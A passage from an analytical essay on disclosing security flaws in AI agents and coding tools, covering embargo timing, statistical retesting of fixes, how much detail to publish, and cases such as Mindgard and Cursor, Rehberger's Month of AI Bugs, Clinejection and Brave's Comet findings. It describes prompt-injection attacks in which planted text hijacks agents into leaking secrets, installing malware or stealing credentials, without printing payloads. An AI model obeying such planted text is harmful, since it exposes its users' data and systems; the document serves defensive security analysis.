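The main difficulty is that nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003, released by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, and found that publicly disclosed flaws had waited longer for a patch than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

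The blog then fitted its own statistical model, a Cox regression, to adjust for severity and other factors. It concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws took 35 percent longer on average, or 63 percent longer in a later version, but it appears to have misread the direction of the effect. In a Cox regression, a positive coefficient means that the event, here a patch, tends to happen sooner, and the blog's average coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The output also has positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors, both of which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found were associated with faster patches.

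The blog's model, read correctly, suggests that vendors patched privately disclosed flaws sooner. This is weak evidence for secrecy because the model fits poorly (its R² is 0.148, where 1 is a perfect fit). But it is a good reason not to treat the 29-day estimate as settled, since the result depends heavily on how an analyst accounts for the kinds of flaws people choose to publish.

The economic argument applies to AI agents better than the old numbers do. A vendor still bears only part of its users' losses, and publicity can still change its priorities, as it did at Lovable. But a hosted agent's vendor doesn't have to prepare an update for thousands of different machines, so a finder can infer little about that vendor from the old estimate of days saved. And if a weakness can't be fully repaired, publication may increase attacks indefinitely.

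These studies also measured how quickly vendors released patches, which is different from how much harm users suffered. A policy could speed up patches and still make users worse off if attackers used the published details quickly enough.

### Whether AI should shorten embargoes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks that embargoes no longer give open-source projects any extra time. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in an OCaml web library that someone found using Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported privately in August. Madhavapeddy asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to look for the same general kind of problem, and it found several related flaws. An AI agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

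Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix publicly for review and expected to release it within a week or two. About ten minutes later, someone was probing Madhavapeddy's website for the flaw.

The probes suggest that posting a fix before users can install it is dangerous, but they are weak evidence against embargoes because the flaw was no longer under embargo by then. They may also have been a coincidence, since automated scanners constantly try this type of attack on web servers, although Madhavapeddy says the probes matched the exact pattern. The quick exploit is better evidence against embargoes, because it required only a rough idea of the problem. But Madhavapeddy also knew which code to search, and an outsider who has heard a rumor may not.

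Madhavapeddy's essay also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. This supports the narrower conclusion that descriptions should be kept private, though today's models need less help. Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* describes ExploitGym, a harder test in which models try to turn reported flaws into working exploits. The best result it quotes is 157 successes in 898 tasks, by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

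Madhavapeddy also reports that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus 7, which means the first attack now comes a week before the patch on average. An embargo can't keep a flaw secret from attackers who already know about it. But this average covers only flaws that someone exploited, so a finder can't use it to estimate how likely an attacker is to find a particular flaw during the embargo.

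Attackers have also become very quick to act once an advisory is published. They first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its advisory appeared, even though nobody had published a proof of concept. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. Users who must install an update may therefore have less than a day to do it, even if the finder holds back the technical details for another 30 days. Users of a hosted service don't have this problem once the service has been repaired.

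Maintainers disagree about whether to keep reports secret until a flaw is fixed. In the mailing-list thread that Dahlman had joined earlier, a participant posting from an AI company's sales address argued that publishing reports adds time pressure and helps attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the work of keeping a report secret can also delay the patch. Secrecy gives little protection if an attacker can find the same flaw with the same tool. Bachmeyer proposed treating duplicate reports as a possible signal to end an embargo and speed up the repair. Alan Coopersmith pointed out that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet name servers seemed to share Jeremy Stanley's doubts about embargoes.

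Stanley had also worried that AI services might train on an embargoed report and reveal the flaw to other users. Dahlman considered this a minor risk, because the mailing lists allow at most 14 days of secrecy and training a new model takes much longer. Dahlman objected more strongly that AI has made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix. Madhavapeddy agrees that repairs are the limiting step, since writing a patch that breaks nothing else still takes a lot of work.

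In the invented example above, suppose AI raises the loss from attacks before publication from $1,000 to $4,000 a day and changes nothing else. The best deadline falls from 40 days to 30, and the total cost is then about $173,000. But a 20-day deadline would cost $293,000, more than the $267,000 cost of having no deadline, because the vendor still takes 30 days to fix the flaw. If AI also made repairs cheaper, a shorter deadline could work.

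*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a compatible conclusion with a different model, in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw to a hacker. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can find an unknown flaw with little effort. AI reduces that effort, which strengthens the case for early disclosure of flaws in software that users install.

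Embargoes should therefore get shorter, but only as fast as vendors can fix flaws. A short embargo is most justified for a hosted agent with a bug in ordinary code, because the vendor can deploy a fix the same day. It is also well justified when several people have reported the same flaw. An open-source project with two volunteer maintainers may need most of a 45-day embargo, and should keep the proposed fix private until release.

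### Checking a fix that varies from run to run

When a vendor says it has fixed an agent, the finder should test the fix by repeating the original attack in the same setup. The finder should start each run in a fresh session and count only the runs in which the agent read the planted text. Some runs should use a different account and outside address, in case the vendor blocked only the ones in the report.

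Suppose the attack fails every time. If it still works on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the attack fails in all 20 runs, the upper bound on its true success rate is about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 300 runs and no success, the bound falls to about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the finder would have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

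Twenty failed attacks in a retest can still be good evidence that the vendor changed something. In the earlier example, an attack worked in 7 of 20 runs, and its true success rate was probably between 18 and 57 percent. Even at 18 percent, an unrepaired agent would resist all 20 attempts only about 2 percent of the time (0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02). But a low remaining success rate can be dangerous. If the rate is 1 percent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

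A partial improvement is harder to confirm. If the attack worked in 7 of 20 runs before the repair and 2 of 20 afterwards, the rate seems to have fallen from 35 to 10 percent. But if the repair had done nothing, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, given nine successes in the 40 runs. The finder should run more trials before telling users that the risk has fallen.

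These calculations apply only to the attacks the finder tried. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 possible wordings, including the finder's original. The finder could run that wording 300 times without a success and correctly report an upper bound of 1 percent on its success rate. But an attacker who tried 300 different wordings on a private account would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that gets past the filter (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and could then send that one to every victim.

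The finder should write new wordings of the attack after the repair, ideally with help from someone who hasn't seen the old ones, and record how much effort it takes to break the agent again. If a tester succeeds within an hour, a determined attacker probably will too. The repair has at least made the attack harder if nobody succeeds in a week, but a more skilled attacker or better automated tool may still get through.

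Some repairs allow a much stronger test. If the vendor says the agent can no longer send files to unknown addresses, the finder can log in as the user and openly ask it to send one. Ordinary code should block the request even if the model tries to comply, so that the wording of a planted instruction no longer matters. If the agent sends the file, or the model itself refuses, the finder has no evidence that such a block exists. The finder should also try the agent's other ways of sending data, since the vendor may have closed only one.

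If a retest shows that a fix is incomplete, the finder has to decide whether to give the vendor more time. Brave faced this when it retested Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, and found the first fix incomplete. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* describes a 2020 rule under which Project Zero records an incomplete fix in the existing report, which may already be public, and sets no new deadline. That rule works for an agent if the vendor promised to restrict what the agent can do and the restriction fails. It is too harsh if the vendor promised only to make the model more resistant to attack and the finder has found another wording that works, because the vendor could never block every wording by a deadline. The finder can avoid this dispute by agreeing with the vendor beforehand on what the fix should prevent and how they will test it.

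## Deciding how much to publish

When the deadline arrives, the finder has to decide how much detail to publish. Bargury would share working prompts openly, as people share malware samples, but many finders hold something back. How much they should hold back depends on what readers can do with the details and how little detail an attacker needs.

### Four levels of detail

| What the finder publishes | What users gain | What other vendors gain | What attackers gain |
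|---|---|---|---|
| A notice naming the product and the harm | A reason to update, turn off a feature or question the vendor | Very little | A hint about where to look |
| A description of the faulty design | A way to judge whether their own setup is at risk | A mistake to look for in their own products | Most of what they need, if the flaw is simple |
| A redacted demonstration, without the attack text or code | Proof that the harm is real | A clearer idea of how serious the mistake is | A target they know is worth the effort |
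| A working exploit | A way to test their defenses | A way to test their own products | An attack they can use at once |

Even a notice is useful, because vendors don't always provide one. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw in the network sandbox of Claude Code, which is supposed to limit where the agent can connect. The fix appeared in public source code on March 27 and in a new version of the product on March 31. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the flaw before researchers reported it. Customers who read only the release notes would not have learned about a flaw that attackers could have found by reading the code changes.

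Other vendors benefit most from a description of the design, because companies that build similar products often make similar mistakes. But describing a simple flaw may amount to explaining how to exploit it.

A redacted demonstration is a good answer to a vendor who calls the flaw theoretical, but it protects users only if attackers would find the missing part hard to work out. Someone who knows which tool a hijacked agent will use to send data out can probably write text that makes the agent use it, after some trial and error. Redacting the text of a prompt injection therefore delays a capable attacker less than redacting the code that exploits a complicated memory error.

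How much to publish also depends on where the software runs. Users of an installed agent can update it once a fix exists. Before then, they can sometimes protect themselves by blocking a program or opening strangers' files on a separate machine. They need a notice on the day the fix is released, or workaround instructions if there is no fix. The remaining details can wait until most users have updated.

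Users of a hosted agent can only disconnect it from their data or stop using it. A notice that names the dangerous connection gives them nearly all the information they can act on, and a working exploit doesn't help them protect themselves further. Once the vendor has fixed the service, even a complete demonstration does its users little harm. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* explains how planted text could extract a user's saved information and location, and reports that Google now prevents this. The security firm Noma showed on video how planted text could steal a company's data through Gemini Enterprise. SC Media reported that Noma had told Google about the flaw in June 2025 and worked with it to resolve the flaw by November. According to Noma, Google did not reveal how its fix worked, so other vendors had to learn from Noma's account. The main remaining danger is that the attack still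 works on a competitor's service, which the finder should check before publishing.

### Mindgard and Cursor

On December 15, 2025, Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, discovered a flaw in Cursor, a code editor that users install on their computers. Opening a project folder in Cursor on Windows could run a program planted in that folder. The program ran with the user's own privileges, without a further click or a warning, and Cursor kept launching it while the folder stayed open. The flaw did not involve an AI model. Programmers routinely open projects written by strangers, so an attacker only had to publish a project containing such a program and wait for someone to open it.

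According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), the firm emailed Cursor's security address the same day and asked three days later whether anyone had received the report. Cursor's security page promised an acknowledgment within five business days (The Hacker News, 2026), but after a month without one, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact. On January 15, Cursor's chief information security officer replied that an automated step had failed to invite the firm to Cursor's private bug bounty on HackerOne.

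Mindgard resubmitted the report there that day. On January 16, the program closed it as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report. HackerOne confirmed on January 20 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for an update on February 16, March 3 and April 1, and wrote to the security chief on March 17, but Cursor never answered. On June 1, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish. On July 14, it released full details, with workarounds for companies and individuals, 211 days after its first report.

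Mindgard called full disclosure "the nuclear option of vulnerability disclosure," appropriate only when everything else had failed. It argued that staying silent longer would have let users keep believing they were safe. Mindgard also wondered whether the sale to SpaceX had distracted Cursor. But Cursor had stopped answering in January, and The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* dates the $60 billion purchase to June.

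Cursor was handling other reports in those months. The security firm Novee had found that a hostile project could make Cursor's AI agent run an attacker's commands through Git, the tool programmers use to track code changes. Mindgard's flaw also involved Git. Cursor fixed Novee's flaw in version 2.5 and published an advisory on February 13, three days before one of the requests it left unanswered. MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the official CVE record, gives the same date. Novee published its own account on April 28 (CSO Online, 2026), giving users about ten weeks to update first.

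Cursor could therefore run a normal disclosure when it accepted a report. It first responded publicly to Mindgard's article through a spokesperson, who told Dark Reading that "we are addressing this", as quoted in It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026). A day after Mindgard published the article, Cursor said in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that the report was out of scope because customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into the editor. It called this arrangement "shared responsibility".

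Cursor added that the flaw affected only Windows, and only folders that already contained a malicious program with one particular name. Customers who worked with untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor also took responsibility for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026), Mindgard accepted that Cursor could decide which reports earned a bounty, but said that whether customers needed a fix was a separate question. Customers can share responsibility only for decisions the software shows them, and people who open a folder to read its contents don't expect that to run a program. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard also said that several other developer tools had received fixes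 for the same kind of flaw. The Hacker News dates one of these fixes, in Git Credential Manager Core, to 2020.

Mindgard has the stronger case. Cursor's argument would have excused Novee's flaw, since that attack also began when a user opened a stranger's project. Unlike Mindgard's, Novee's attack escaped a sandbox that Cursor provided, so Cursor could see it as a broken safeguard. But Cursor eventually changed the behavior Mindgard had reported too. In August, it announced that the editor would no longer run the planted program when someone opened the folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

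It is less clear that publication caused the repair. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer wrote that press reports quoted a spokesperson as saying the company had addressed the flaw on July 13, the day before Mindgard published its article. The customer's tests suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted program, even without Workspace Trust. Cursor confirmed in the thread that it had changed this behavior, but gave no date. If July 13 is right, publication came too late to cause the change, although Mindgard's warning in June might have caused it. But Cursor did not mention a repair in its July 15 statement, and its spokesperson had just described the work as unfinished.

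Mindgard could have helped settle this by testing again before it published. Its founder told The Hacker News that the newest version the firm had checked was the one it tested on April 30, 75 days earlier. Its article also gives two different figures for how many versions Cursor had released since the report, more than 197 and more than 70. Before calling a flaw unfixed, a finder should test the current release that day, because readers need to know whether updating will protect them.

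Mindgard had little room to publish a partial account of the flaw. Administrators need the planted program's name to block it, but an attacker who knows the name and what Cursor does with it needs almost nothing else. Mindgard could still have published a notice in March, when the customary 90 days ran out, telling people not to open strangers' projects in Cursor on Windows. That would have protected many users without revealing the name, and Mindgard could have published the rest later.

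Such a notice would have given attackers a hint, but they soon got a bigger one from another firm. In June, Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (2026) described similar flaws in several AI coding tools, including Cursor's command-line product. The Hacker News reports that GitHub paid Cymulate a bounty and then lowered its rating of the flaw, while Google accepted the report as valid. OpenAI and Cursor rejected theirs. None of the four had released a fix when Cymulate published. Describing a shared mistake gives other vendors a chance to correct it, but they may not do so.

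Customers mostly needed something simpler, a short official statement from Cursor. The customer on the forum said their company's security team had suspended use of Cursor when the news broke and could find no official statement to check it against. The Hacker News had searched all 33 of Cursor's published advisories and found nothing about the flaw. The flaw received a CVE on July 17, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* credits Mindgard and links to an advisory from VulnCheck, another security firm, but to none from Cursor. One paragraph from Cursor with a version number would have answered the customer's question, and Cursor staff replied in the thread accepting the criticism.

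### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who also found the Claude data leak described earlier, has made more of these decisions publicly than almost anyone. In August 2025, he ran a series called the Month of AI Bugs on his blog, Embrace The Red. The series' *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, covering OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and one of its MCP servers, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon's Q Developer and Kiro, and independent products such as Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, Manus, Amp, OpenHands and Cline.

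Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that many vendors had fixed them quickly, some within days, while others had ignored reports for months and a few had stopped replying. The series was meant to teach people about the risks, and the project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), adds the aim of holding unresponsive vendors accountable.

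Anthropic responded well when Rehberger reported on May 26 that planted text could make Claude Code leak secrets from a programmer's computer. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the company rated the flaw as high severity, fixed it by June 6 and assigned it a CVE. Rehberger published the complete demonstration in August, when most users had probably already received the fix because Claude Code updates itself.

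Amazon fixed a similar flaw in Q Developer, a coding assistant with more than a million downloads, but reporting it was difficult. Rehberger first emailed an address he found on the project's GitHub page. Amazon then sent him to its HackerOne program, which didn't yet cover its AI products. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger couldn't tell which version contained the fix, and Amazon published no advisory or CVE. His post may therefore have been the only notice many users received.

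He published less detail when a vendor had not fixed the flaw. Windsurf acknowledged his May 30 report but then ignored his questions. About three months later, Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* described two ways the editor could leak a programmer's secrets. It showed the attack on video but left out the planted text that triggered it, because the flaws were still unfixed. The post prompted Windsurf to tell him that it would work on fixes, though it gave no date.

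Nobody at Cline, another coding agent, triaged his report of May 29. After 35 days, he opened a public issue that did not describe the flaws but said nobody was looking at the project's security reports. Someone closed the issue the same day, but no discussion of a fix followed. After more than 90 days, he published a demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Cline*, leaving out the core of the planted text, and advised users to require approval before the agent read files. He warned that this would not protect secrets already in the conversation.

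Rehberger was less cautious with Jules, a coding agent that runs on Google's machines. On June 1, he reported that planted text could make Jules install malware and hand control to an outsider. Google classified this as an abuse risk and closed the report on June 13 because it was already tracking the problem. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* says Google did not answer his questions about when it would act. He published on August 14, 74 days after his report, and included a screenshot of the planted text.

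This is harder to defend than the Windsurf post. Jules users could keep the agent away from private code and untrusted material without seeing the text. But Rehberger found such attacks surprisingly straightforward, so redacting the text might not have delayed an attacker for long. He waited longer with Devin, another hosted agent. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (2025) appeared more than 120 days after his report. By then, Devin's maker, Cognition, had acknowledged the report but had not answered several questions about a fix.

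Rehberger saved his most dangerous demonstration for last. The program could spread from one programmer's projects to another's by hijacking any of four coding agents (Copilot, Amp, Q Developer and Kiro). Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* explained how it worked only after the vendors had patched the flaws the program used. While testing it, he made the program require approval before changing each project.

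Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had left an alarming number of flaws open after 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. This explanation partly fits Jules, which needs the internet for some of its work, although Rehberger noted that OpenAI's Codex blocked arbitrary internet access by default. It doesn't fit Cline, which leaked data by loading images from untrusted sites. Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in Copilot, so a product could clearly stay useful after the repair.

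### Comparing the risks with numbers

A finder with an unfixed flaw can compare silence with publication by estimating each user's risk. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the vendor needs 180 days to fix the flaw, and attackers have a 0.2 percent chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that they find it before the fix is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.30

If attackers who find the flaw attack everyone, and nobody has taken precautions, each user faces a risk of about 30 percent. If publishing the flaw raises the chance of an attack to 60 percent but lets half the users protect themselves, the average risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as before. If only a tenth of users can do so, the average risk is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

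| Choice | Chance of attack | Users still exposed | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence for 180 days | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Publication, half protect themselves | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Publication, a tenth protect themselves | 60% | 90% | 54% |

With these numbers, publication is better only if more than about half the users will act on it. That many might act for an installed product with an easy workaround. That is less likely for a hosted agent that people need for their work, because they can protect themselves only by giving up some or all of its functions. If a tenth of users can act, silence is safer unless the fix is more than about 388 days away (1 − 0.998³⁸⁸ ≈ 0.54).

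The result depends heavily on the daily chance of discovery, which nobody can measure for a particular flaw. If that chance is 0.4 percent, the risk from staying silent is 51 percent, nearly as high as the risk from publishing when a tenth of users can act. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant. YesWeHack (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly updates covered a record 622 CVEs in July 2026 and 419 in August, compared with 57 to 172 in the previous 12 months. These counts include only flaws that were reported or that Microsoft found, so they don't measure how quickly attackers are working, but tools that help defenders find flaws faster can also help attackers.

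The calculation also uses a set repair date, but publication may lead the vendor to repair the flaw sooner. If a vendor can repair a hosted service within hours of a public post, attackers have only those hours to exploit the flaw, so a 60 percent chance of attack is probably far too high. For an installed product, 60 percent may be too low, because the published attack will keep working on users who don't install the fix.

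The sum also counts all attacks equally. An attacker who finds a flaw privately may steal data for months before anyone looks for the theft, while defenders will be watching for an attack they have read about. But a published attack may reach more people, because many attackers can use it at once. The sum leaves out users of competing products, who may benefit if their vendor corrects the same mistake or suffer if it doesn't. It also leaves out the harm done by protective measures, such as lost work when a company suspends a tool.

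Finally, a finder has options between the two in the example, which are silence and a publication that doubles the risk of attack. Suppose a notice without technical details raises the chance of attack only to 40 percent, while half the users still protect themselves. The average risk is then 20 percent, lower than with either silence or full publication. A finder should therefore estimate how many more users each detail would protect, and leave out the details that would protect almost nobody.

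### Whether to publish exploit code

Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at the security firm Rapid7, supports publishing working exploit code in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. McKee argues that well-funded attackers will write their own exploits for any flaw worth using. If nobody publishes one, only those attackers understand how the attack works, and defenders can't test whether their tools would detect it. McKee thinks AI strengthens this argument because security companies can now give a published exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds.

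McKee also gives some of the best evidence for the other side. In December 2025, attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, against more than 50 organizations within hours. McKee concedes that unskilled attackers run published code they don't understand and that this makes attacks more likely. Culp wrote in 2001 about worms whose creators had copied published code in much the same way.

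Withholding exploit code doesn't guarantee much of a delay, however, since attackers tried to exploit marimo soon after its advisory came out. The React2Shell attacks therefore can't show how many organizations would have escaped if the finder and others had kept their code private. Estimating that would require comparing similar flaws with and without published exploits.

McKee's argument about detection is also weaker for many AI agents, because customers can't add filters to a hosted service and rewording a prompt may defeat a filter anyway. For a prompt injection, a description of what the hijacked agent did usually helps defenders more than the prompt itself, because they can restrict that action no matter how the attacker words the instruction.

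A later flaw at Cline provides evidence for both sides. In December 2025, the project set up an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub, and anyone with a GitHub account could send it planted text. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) showed that an attacker could use the agent to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software and then send malware to its users. adnanthekhan reported the flaw on January 1 and tried several times to reach the company. After 39 days without a substantive reply, adnanthekhan published the full method, including an example of the planted text. Cline removed the agent the same day and later called its slow response unacceptable.

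Someone else had apparently found a way in before then. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's release system failed in ways that matched the traces of Cacheract, an attack tool the finder had written and published during earlier research. It is unclear whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher, or whether they entered through the AI agent. But silence had apparently not kept attackers away, and the finder's own public code may have helped one of them.

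On February 10, an anonymous person emailed the finder, claiming to have working Cline credentials. The finder passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) also records this release. The altered version installed an extra program on users' computers, and Cline took about eight hours to release a replacement.

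The timeline doesn't show whether the intruder stole that credential before the article appeared or in the hours between its publication and Cline's removal of the agent. Either way, a shorter article could have done the same good by describing the agent's excessive permissions and warning users to turn off automatic updates. That would have told users what to do and put Cline under public pressure. The example text and detailed steps mainly helped people who wanted to repeat the attack.

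Cacheract raised a more lasting problem because it worked against many projects that used GitHub's automation, and a repair at Cline did not protect the others. A finder who wants to help defenders test their systems can first share such a tool privately with the affected vendors and security companies.

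## When the finder sells a rival product or a security tool

Many companies that look for flaws in AI agents sell security services or competing products. Mindgard, which published the Cursor flaw, sells security testing. These companies can pay skilled people to search for flaws. They also profit if the vendor's customers become alarmed, so readers may reasonably wonder whether they have exaggerated.

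Three disclosures from 2025 show how to judge a finder with a commercial interest in the flaw. Replit employees reported that apps made with Lovable, a competing AI coding service, were leaking their users' data. Brave, a browser maker, reported that planted text could hijack Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. SquareX, which sells browser security software, reported that Comet contained a hidden way to run commands on users' computers.

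### Replit and Lovable

Apps made with Lovable often store their data in Supabase, a separate database service, and each visitor's browser contacts the database directly. Rules in the database determine which records a visitor may read. If the rules are missing or wrong, a visitor can get records that the app itself would never show them.

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, found that a Lovable-made site called Linkable exposed the email addresses of about 500 users to anyone. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer says he pointed this out in a public reply to Lovable on X. Lovable denied the problem, then deleted its posts and the site. The site later returned with a $2 fee.

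Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to check 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. It found databases with inadequate rules in 170 of them, about 10 percent. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21 and identified himself as a Replit employee in the second sentence. Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but, by his account, never responded to the substance of his email.

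On April 14, a Palantir engineer announced on X that he had found the same weakness. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck for hackers*, reported that the engineer had collected home addresses, personal debts and other data in just 47 minutes. The same day, Replit's staff sent Lovable and Supabase a formal notice that they would publish in 45 days. They published on May 29, 69 days after the first email. The notice shows that Replit's staff chose the 45-day period themselves, citing CERT/CC's guide, although Albergotti wrote that the US vulnerability database had given Lovable that time.

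Lovable had meanwhile released a scanner that checked apps before publication. Palmer objected that it checked only whether database rules existed, not whether they worked. On the day he published, Lovable wrote on X, "We're not yet where we want to be in terms of security". But it disputed the CVE on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) still listed the dispute in April 2026.

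Someone with no connection to Replit also found the leak, so its existence is not in doubt. The companies disagree about who should have prevented it. Lovable's position is weak because, as Albergotti reported, it had told users in April that apps made with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". It had also chosen a design that is hard to get right, and many of its customers had no technical training. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that people can connect users directly to a database safely, but that the odds of doing it correctly are "extremely low".

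When Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, criticized Lovable on X, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, answered with a mock list of instructions for being Replit's founder: start a decade ahead, let a small European competitor overtake you, copy it, then bash it for being insecure. In that reply, Osika did not address whether strangers could read customers' data. Albergotti thought Replit's own approach, which tries to limit the damage an app can do, was "no doubt a big part" of the company's motive for speaking out.

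### Whether Replit's tests were justified

Lovable had dismissed a report about one site, so Palmer and Low had good reason to check whether other sites had the same problem. But their script requested whole tables of data from strangers' apps, so employees of Replit, a competitor, received private records about people who had never dealt with Replit. Palmer also published four Linkable users' email addresses, partly masked, as a sample.

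They could have made twenty apps of their own with Lovable, accepted the default settings and counted how many leaked invented data. This would have been better evidence against Lovable's defaults, because the owner of a showcased app may have changed its settings. If they also wanted to estimate how many live apps were leaking, a random sample would have been enough. With 150 apps and the rate they found, the 95 percent margin of error is

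1.96 × √(0.103 × 0.897 / 150) ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points. The script would have found inadequate rules in about 15 apps instead of 170, and it could have requested a single record from each.

A complete scan has the advantage of identifying every owner who needs a warning. But in the statement, Palmer describes warning only the owners of Linkable and urges Lovable to notify its users.

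The record that Palmer added to Linkable in late May is harder to justify. He created an entry in his own name and marked it as paid, bypassing the site's payment system. A Lovable employee was maintaining the site, so the test showed that even the company's own staff had not protected their data. It also showed that a stranger could change records as well as read them. The April notice had rated the flaw as having no effect on data integrity, which gives a CVSS score of 8.6, or "high". Adding a limited ability to change data raises it to 9.3, or "critical", the score INCIBE lists.

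Palmer could have built an app and proved the same point without touching anyone else's. On its *Security* page, Replit tells people who test its service not to interfere with or disrupt it. One false record probably disrupted nothing, but Replit would presumably object if a competitor's employee marked an unpaid order as paid in an app on its platform.

Palmer (2025) handled publication better than testing. In *CVE-2025-48757*, he withheld the scripts and explained how owners could correct their database rules. He also appended his emails to the statement, so readers can check what he told Lovable and when. The advisory is less clear about what Lovable did. It lists a vendor response on April 15 and a patch on April 24, but also says no patch is available, apparently because Palmer didn't think the scanner fixed the flaw.

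### Brave and Comet

Brave was developing an agent for its assistant, Leo, when its engineers examined competing products. They found that a web page could hijack Perplexity's Comet browser when a user asked Comet to summarize the page. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib showed that text in a Reddit comment could make Comet collect the user's email address and a login code and post both publicly. An attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

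Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity deployed a first fix within two days. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. On August 11, it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. Two days later, the attack no longer seemed to work. Brave published on August 20, 26 days after its report. After publishing, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack.

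Brave gave Perplexity only a week's notice, compared with CERT/CC's 45 days, but it had already told the company about the flaw and believed that users were safe. Its mistake was relying on a week-old test. Trying new wordings just before publication might have revealed the problem while the details were still private. Perplexity was also too confident. According to PPC Land, its head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it.

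Brave's other disclosures help show whether it treated Perplexity unusually. Their dates come from Brave's own posts, including Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* and *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* confirms the dates for Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents use the web.

| Product | Brave's report | Fix | Publication |
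|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, hidden text | July 25, 2025 | Apparent fix by August 13, later found incomplete | August 20 |
| Fellou | August 20, 2025 | None listed | October 21 |
| Comet, text in screenshots | October 1, 2025 | None listed | October 21 |
| Opera Neon | October 14, 2025 | October 21 | After Opera's own post on October 23 |
| Mozilla Tabstack | May 13, 2026 | June 1 | June 2026 |

Opera first closed Brave's report as not applicable, then explained that it had done so by accident and asked for time, so Brave waited. In October, Brave gave Perplexity only 20 days, with notice of publication one day after the report, while it gave the makers of Fellou 62. Brave may have been in a hurry to embarrass Perplexity, or it may have lost patience with a vendor whose earlier fix had failed. Perplexity also may not have asked for more time.

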